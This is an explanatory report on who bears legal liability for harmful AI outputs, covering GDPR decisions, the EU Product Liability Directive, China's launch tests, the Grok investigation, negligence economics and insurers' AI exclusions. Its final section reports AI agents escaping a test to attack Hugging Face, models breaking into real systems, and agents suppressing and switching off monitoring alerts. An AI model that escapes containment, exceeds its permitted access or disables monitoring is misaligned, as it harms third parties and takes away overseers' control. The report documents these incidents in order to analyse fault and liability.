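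Italy went further, but its decision was later overturned. In late 2024, its data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the authority found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users. The authority also cited an unreported data breach and missing age checks.

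On March 18, 2026, a court in Rome annulled both the fine and the campaign. PPC Land reports that the judge considered only whether Italy had the power to decide the case, not whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the authority in that country. Ireland's authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision, so the Italian authority should have transferred the case. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority has published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

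A task force of the national authorities came nearest to a European answer in a preliminary report published in May 2024. It said that companies can't excuse breaking the GDPR by claiming that compliance is technically impossible. It also considered warnings about errors useful but not enough to meet the duty of accuracy. If Ireland adopts this view, OpenAI won't be able to defend itself by explaining that it can't correct a model. But the GDPR's phrase "every reasonable step" could be read less strictly, so that a company that tests, blocks and searches might comply even if an occasional false statement gets through.

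### When the product is defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), may require a company to pay if its model injures someone, but it doesn't require the company to explain or correct the model. The directive expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems. A manufacturer is strictly liable for harm caused by a defect, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

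The directive covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from December 9. Member states have to write the rules into national law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that by late summer three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Where a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't use the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on the older national law.

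Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a painkiller is safe with a blood thinner, follows the answer and ends up in the hospital with internal bleeding. Under the directive, a claim would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the conversation and the medical records. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It must take trade secrets into account.
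2. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.
3. If the company discloses everything but the case is still too complex, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both. The user must face "excessive difficulties" in proving them and show that they are at least likely.
4. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, for instance by showing that the user had already taken the painkiller before asking.

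The preamble gives machine learning as an example of technology that can make proof excessively difficult, and says claimants need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make their case harder to prove. Under ordinary rules of proof, an injured person who can't show what went wrong will probably lose, so an opaque system helps the defendant. Here, a company that argues that nobody can trace the answer through billions of weights also gives the court a reason to apply the presumption in the claimant's favor.

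Reed Smith notes that courts must be able to order companies to present evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, which may mean compiling new summaries. A company can do this with logs, test results and records of changes to the model. It could also hand over the model's weights and activations, but current interpretability methods can rarely use them to explain why the model gave a particular answer. The directive does not make the company liable merely because no such explanation exists. With good logs and tests, it may still be able to show that the answer was safe or that something else caused the bleeding.

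Under the state-of-the-art defense, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the company's own engineers knew. Hallucination is well documented, so a company could hardly argue that it was undiscoverable, even if nobody knew how to eliminate it. The defense might work better for a fault that appears only with an unusual cue and that no known test would have revealed.

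The rules will differ somewhat between countries. Finland excludes this defense, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions, though the directive may not allow that. A company also can't rely on having released a safe version. Januschewsky points out that faulty updates and missing security updates can lead to liability while the manufacturer controls the software, and providers control a hosted chatbot for as long as it runs.

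One of the directive's two important limits is the kind of harm it covers. People can claim for physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They can't claim for damage to their reputation alone, so Orrowby would need to show, for example, that the accusation had made her ill. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that money lost through an AI agent is also excluded. The directive therefore suits claims over dangerous advice far better than claims over defamation.

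The other limit is that the preamble does not count information as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader who suffered a skin reaction after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. The court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information too. An injured user would reply that the software generated the advice, so the defect lies in the software. The preamble's wording allows both arguments, and courts will have to choose between them.

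### A permitted failure rate in China

China regulates what chatbots write more directly than the EU does, but its technical standards allow for some wrong answers. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, give companies that offer these services to the public the legal responsibilities of an online content producer. A company that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities.

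The April 2023 draft went much further. It required generated content to be true and accurate, and it gave companies three months after discovering a forbidden output to prevent the model from generating it again, through further training or similar methods. The final version requires only "effective measures" to improve accuracy and drops the three-month deadline. Companies must still retrain or otherwise correct the model, but they no longer have to prove that the output can't recur.

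The measures penalize violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, which include fines. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue warnings and order corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious.

China requires companies to pass a security assessment before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion. In February 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that set numerical thresholds for this assessment. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted this approach in November 2025. The table gives the main tests from the 2024 document.

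| What the company samples | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about 31 kinds of risk | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

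A company can carry out these tests, and a regulator can repeat them. With 1,000 independent questions, a model that fails 8% of the time has about a 99% chance of passing the second test, and one that fails 12% of the time has only about a 3% chance. The last test also stops companies from passing the others with a model that refuses almost everything.

But an average can hide a serious fault. The test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, and as few as 20 of them may concern damage to someone's reputation. A random sample of 1,000 would then include about ten. A model that defamed someone in all ten answers would lose one percentage point and could still pass. The test was designed to decide whether a service may launch, and Orrowby could learn almost nothing from it about whether the accusation against her will return.

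A company that passes must also deal with illegal outputs that appear later. In June 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against misuse. That phase focused on products such as unregistered services and tools for undressing people in photographs, so the total is little evidence of how the authorities treat a registered chatbot that makes an isolated mistake.

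### The unfinished investigation of Grok

The EU's Digital Services Act also does not require perfect outputs. Very large platforms such as X must identify the serious risks their services create and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. On January 26, 2026, after Grok had produced sexualized images of real people, the European Commission opened an investigation of X. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, identifies the relevant duties as Articles 34 and 35.

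X could have met the duty to assess risks without understanding Grok's weights. It needed to recognize that people might use an image editor open to millions to undress someone in a picture, try some requests and record the results. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a low risk.

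X might argue that its reports need not cover Grok because Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle examines the legal and technical connections between the two and concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. This question may matter more to the case than any technical limit on image filters.

The investigation was still open in early December 2026. If the Commission finds that X broke the law over Grok, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. X's existing €120 million fine under the same law was for blue checkmarks and other breaches unrelated to Grok. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging that fine in court with the support of the US government.

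### Duties compared with present abilities

| Duty | What a company would need to be able to do | Can it do this now? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, accuracy | Prevent false statements about people | Partly. Source checks and training reduce them but can't rule them out. |
| GDPR, access and sources | Find one person's data and the source of a statement | It can search for a name, but often can't tell which person a text refers to. An invented statement may have no source. |
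| GDPR, correction | Replace a false fact in every answer | It can block the fact or supply a web page. Changes to the weights are unreliable. |
| GDPR, erasure | Remove a person's data from the model | It can block outputs and exclude the data from the next model. It has no proven way to remove the data from the current one. |
| Product Liability Directive, disclosure | Present relevant evidence in an understandable form | Yes for logs and tests, rarely for the computation behind an answer. |
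| Product Liability Directive, compensation | Pay for covered injuries caused by a defect | Yes. It does not need to explain the defect or be able to repair it. |
| China, launch tests | Reach set pass rates on sampled questions | Yes, the pass rates are measurable and allow some failures. |
| China, illegal outputs | Stop the output, remove it and correct the model | It can stop and remove a known output, but can't guarantee that the model won't produce it in other words. |
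| Digital Services Act | Assess serious risks and take reasonable measures | Yes, though companies and regulators may disagree about what is reasonable. |

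## Do companies lack the means, or have they not used them?

Google told the Munich judges that liability would make AI in search impossible, and xAI told the Amsterdam judge that nobody could guarantee perfect safeguards. If they are right, courts are holding companies responsible for a limit of the technology. Critics reply that neither company had to release its feature. The disagreement is partly about what companies could have prevented and partly about who should pay for errors that nobody can prevent.

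### The case for making the company pay

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that an AI system is the agent of whoever deploys it. If Google hired people to write its summaries, it would be liable for their mistakes. Excusing the company when software does the same work would reward it for replacing the writers. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and lost. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, held that a chatbot could not make a binding promise for its provider.

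On this view, a company's inability to explain its model is a reason for caution and does not excuse the harm the model causes. The company can test the model, restrict it to subjects where it can check the answers, or decide not to release it. Ada Orrowby can do none of these things, and she earns nothing from the chatbot. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* adds that such liability would encourage companies to spend more on safeguards and on understanding their models. The liability would apply to whoever runs the model, so a company could not escape it by using someone else's open model.

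Schneier and Sanders accept that some products, such as AI lawyers and doctors, might become unprofitable. They estimate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries per second, but this assumes that every search returns a summary and that about 10% are wrong. If only one search in five returned a summary, the figure would be about 3,200. They acknowledge that most of these errors are harmless, but the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing in Ontario because a Google summary falsely called him a sex offender.

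The comparison with human agents supports a narrower rule than it seems to. A careful employer must still pay for harm an employee causes, but only if the employee did something wrong. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports a British legal task force's view that an AI system can't owe anyone a duty, so nobody can be liable for its conduct as an employer is for an employee's.

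Courts could instead ask whether a person who gave the same answer would have been careless. A pharmacist who approved a dangerous combination of painkiller and blood thinner would probably have been careless, but one who relied on a respected reference book that turned out to be wrong might not have been. For most kinds of harm, treating the chatbot like a human agent would therefore leave some victims without compensation.

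### The case for requiring fault

Providers can argue that they would pay for the harm from wrong answers while users receive most of the benefit from right ones, so a company might withdraw a feature that does more good than harm. Some users also work hard to provoke harmful outputs, and even a company that takes every reasonable precaution can't prevent every such output.

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, defends fault-based liability on broader grounds. AI uses vary too much for one strict rule, since an AI-enabled treadmill is far less dangerous than a demolition robot. Existing law on negligence and defective products has adapted to new technologies before, and legislators can write special rules for potentially catastrophic uses. Henderson also argues that no current theory of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, could justify a separate system for AI harms.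 Under such a system, someone injured by a careful company's software would receive compensation even though the same injury caused by a careful person might go uncompensated.

Other scholars would apply different rules to different harms. Soyer and Tettenborn's *Artificial intelligence and civil liability* proposes strict liability for injury and death, and fault-based liability for damage to dignity or reputation. Orrowby would then have to prove carelessness, while a patient injured by a chatbot's advice would not have to. Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) likewise proposes choosing among negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation according to the setting.

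Requiring claimants to prove fault is hard on them because the company holds most of the evidence. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would keep the requirement but use disclosure rules to make fault easier to prove. Wu also argues that companies should not automatically escape liability when a user's conduct directly caused the harm. This seems right for misuse that a company could easily foresee, but holding the company liable would be unfair if a user spent weeks finding an obscure way around good safeguards.

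### Which failures could companies have prevented?

Some harmful outputs follow from a product decision. For example, Grok produced sexualized images of real people after xAI let users edit photographs without checking that the people in them had consented. xAI blamed the users, but it could have launched the feature with the ban on undressing real people that it added only after the abuse.

Companies can make other failures rarer if they accept higher costs or a less useful product. For example, Google could have compared the Munich summaries with the linked pages. It could have limited this check to accusations against named people and firms, because withholding every answer with an unsupported claim would have made the product much less useful. Guessing is another such failure, since its rate varies widely between leading models.

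A third group of failures remains even after a company has taken every known measure. For example, testers still found one serious weakness in Anthropic's filters against requests for help with weapons. The company could fix that weakness, but it couldn't know whether there were others. It could also have refused all chemistry questions, but that would have seriously hindered students and scientists. The filter would still have had to detect chemistry questions that attackers had disguised, so the company could have removed the risk completely only by withdrawing the model.

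The accusation against Orrowby has elements of all three. The provider decided to let its chatbot answer questions about private individuals. It could greatly reduce the 10% error rate by training the model to admit ignorance and by checking accusations against sources. Even then, a chatbot that answers questions about people will probably make a few false accusations.

### When is it careless to skip a precaution?

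In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence in a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution and:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution prevents only part of the harm, only that part counts.

Suppose one chatbot answer in 1,000 accuses someone of a crime, and one in a million does so falsely, causing $10,000 of harm on average. A source check would stop 90% of the false accusations. It would cost $2 million a year to build and maintain, plus one cent for each accusation it checks. All of these numbers are hypothetical.

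| Answers per year | False accusations without the check | Harm the check prevents | Cost of the check | Negligent to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | $9,000 | $2.00 million | No |
| 100 million | 100 | $900,000 | $2.00 million | No |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | $9 million | $2.01 million | Yes |
| 100 billion | 100,000 | $900 million | $3 million | Yes |

The conclusion changes at about 222 million answers a year. The error rate is the same in every row, but the harm grows with use while most of the cost is fixed. A large provider therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its errors are rare. A small company might also have to use the check if it could buy it cheaply from a larger provider.

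The test does not justify every precaution. If the provider with a billion answers a year checked all of them, the checks would cost $10 million. If the software also deleted many true claims, making each answer worth five cents less to its reader, that would add $50 million, for a total of $62 million including the fixed cost. If the checks prevented only $9 million in harm, all of it from false accusations, the provider would not be negligent to limit the check to accusations.

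In practice, the provider doesn't know P, the model's rate of false accusations. Nobody can calculate it from the model's weights, the way an engineer can estimate when a rope will break from its material and thickness. The provider has to test the model, and by the rule of three, even 30,000 tests with no false accusations would leave a possible rate of up to one in 10,000. At a billion answers a year, the check might therefore prevent between zero and $900 million of harm. The provider would need about 13 million tests with no false accusations to show that the check is not worth $2.01 million.

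When the claimant has to prove negligence, this uncertainty may even discourage companies from testing, because a measured error rate could give the claimant the number they lack. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm whether or not it has measured the rate, so it has more to gain from measuring it. This is a good argument for the critics' position, though disclosure rules or mandatory tests could reduce the problem without strict liability.

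Uncertainty is a weaker excuse once someone complains, because the provider can then measure how often the chatbot accuses Orrowby. If 50 people a year ask about her and one answer in ten contains the false accusation, about five people will read it. If each of them costs her $2,000 in lost business, she loses $10,000 a year. If the provider could have an employee block the accusation for $500, it would be careless not to.

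In the same example, a provider with a billion answers a year would still make 100 false accusations after the check, causing $1 million of harm. The victims would usually bear that loss under a fault-based rule, but strict liability would shift it to the provider, at a cost of a tenth of a cent per answer. Few companies would withdraw a useful product over that. But if each error caused $1 million of harm, as a serious medical injury might, the cost would be ten cents per answer, and some companies probably would withdraw their products. Providers that predict withdrawals could support the claim by publishing their error rates and costs.

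### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurers specialize in estimating probabilities and losses, but some are unwilling to do so for language models. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* relays a November 2025 Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if AI played only a minor part. Another insurer, Mosaic, declined to cover large language models, and its Dennis Bertram called AI outputs "too much of a black box", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*.

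In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, described in Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that normally includes defamation. Another removes cover only for bodily injury and property damage linked to a company's products and completed work. The third, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so it would leave a company without that cover for a claim like Orrowby's.

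Major insurers moved quickly to make these exclusions available. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the ISO forms or their own versions by April. By mid-2026, a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. This figure may exaggerate the change, because a filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show how many customers have lost cover. AIG, for example, told the Financial Times in 2025 that it had no plans to use its exclusions.

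*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives two main reasons for insurers' caution. They have little history of AI losses to base prices on, and one error can lead to thousands of identical claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will almost never have more than 25. If the companies all use the same model and any fault affects them all at once, the insurer will have no claims in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $1 billion of claims in the other. The expected cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer.

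This is a problem for Henderson's argument, which relies partly on insurance to compensate victims when the law does not. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), no state-licensed insurer offers a product that replaces the lost cover. The law firm Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of AI cover for now, but notes that these policies were not designed for all liability from AI outputs. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), the head of the insurance broker Marsh warns of "real confusion and uncertainty".

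The gap may be temporary. Lyons compares it to the early years of cyberattacks, when insurers first excluded the losses from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for them. Insurers that sold separate cover for AI would have reason to ask for test results and charge companies with better safeguards less. For now, a small business with a chatbot may have to pay a claim itself, and if it can't, the person harmed may get nothing.

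### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of the company's AI agents escaped from a test. The harm came from the agents' actions rather than a false statement, but the dispute is again about whether the company could have prevented it. California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

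Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, broke its internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. It also admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

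Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, but his argument is largely about fault. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him comparing AI with cars and toys: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". The state can make this case without explaining why the agents attacked, because it only has to show that OpenAI knew they might do something like this and failed to contain them.

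The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total at most $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer it found OpenAI had misled. Even then, the orders to change its practices could matter more to the company than the penalties.

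OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company says it has published detailed reports since July, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. Xinhua reports that the company was also setting up more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and increasing monitoring.

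The reply is partly convincing. Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests, and neither company has found a reliable way to train such behavior out of its models. But isolating a test environment is ordinary computer security and requires no understanding of a model's weights. OpenAI's later improvements suggest that it could have done more before July, though California's rules of evidence generally bar claimants from using later safety measures to prove earlier negligence. Containment is getting harder. Boone cites a report published in October in which OpenAI said that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.
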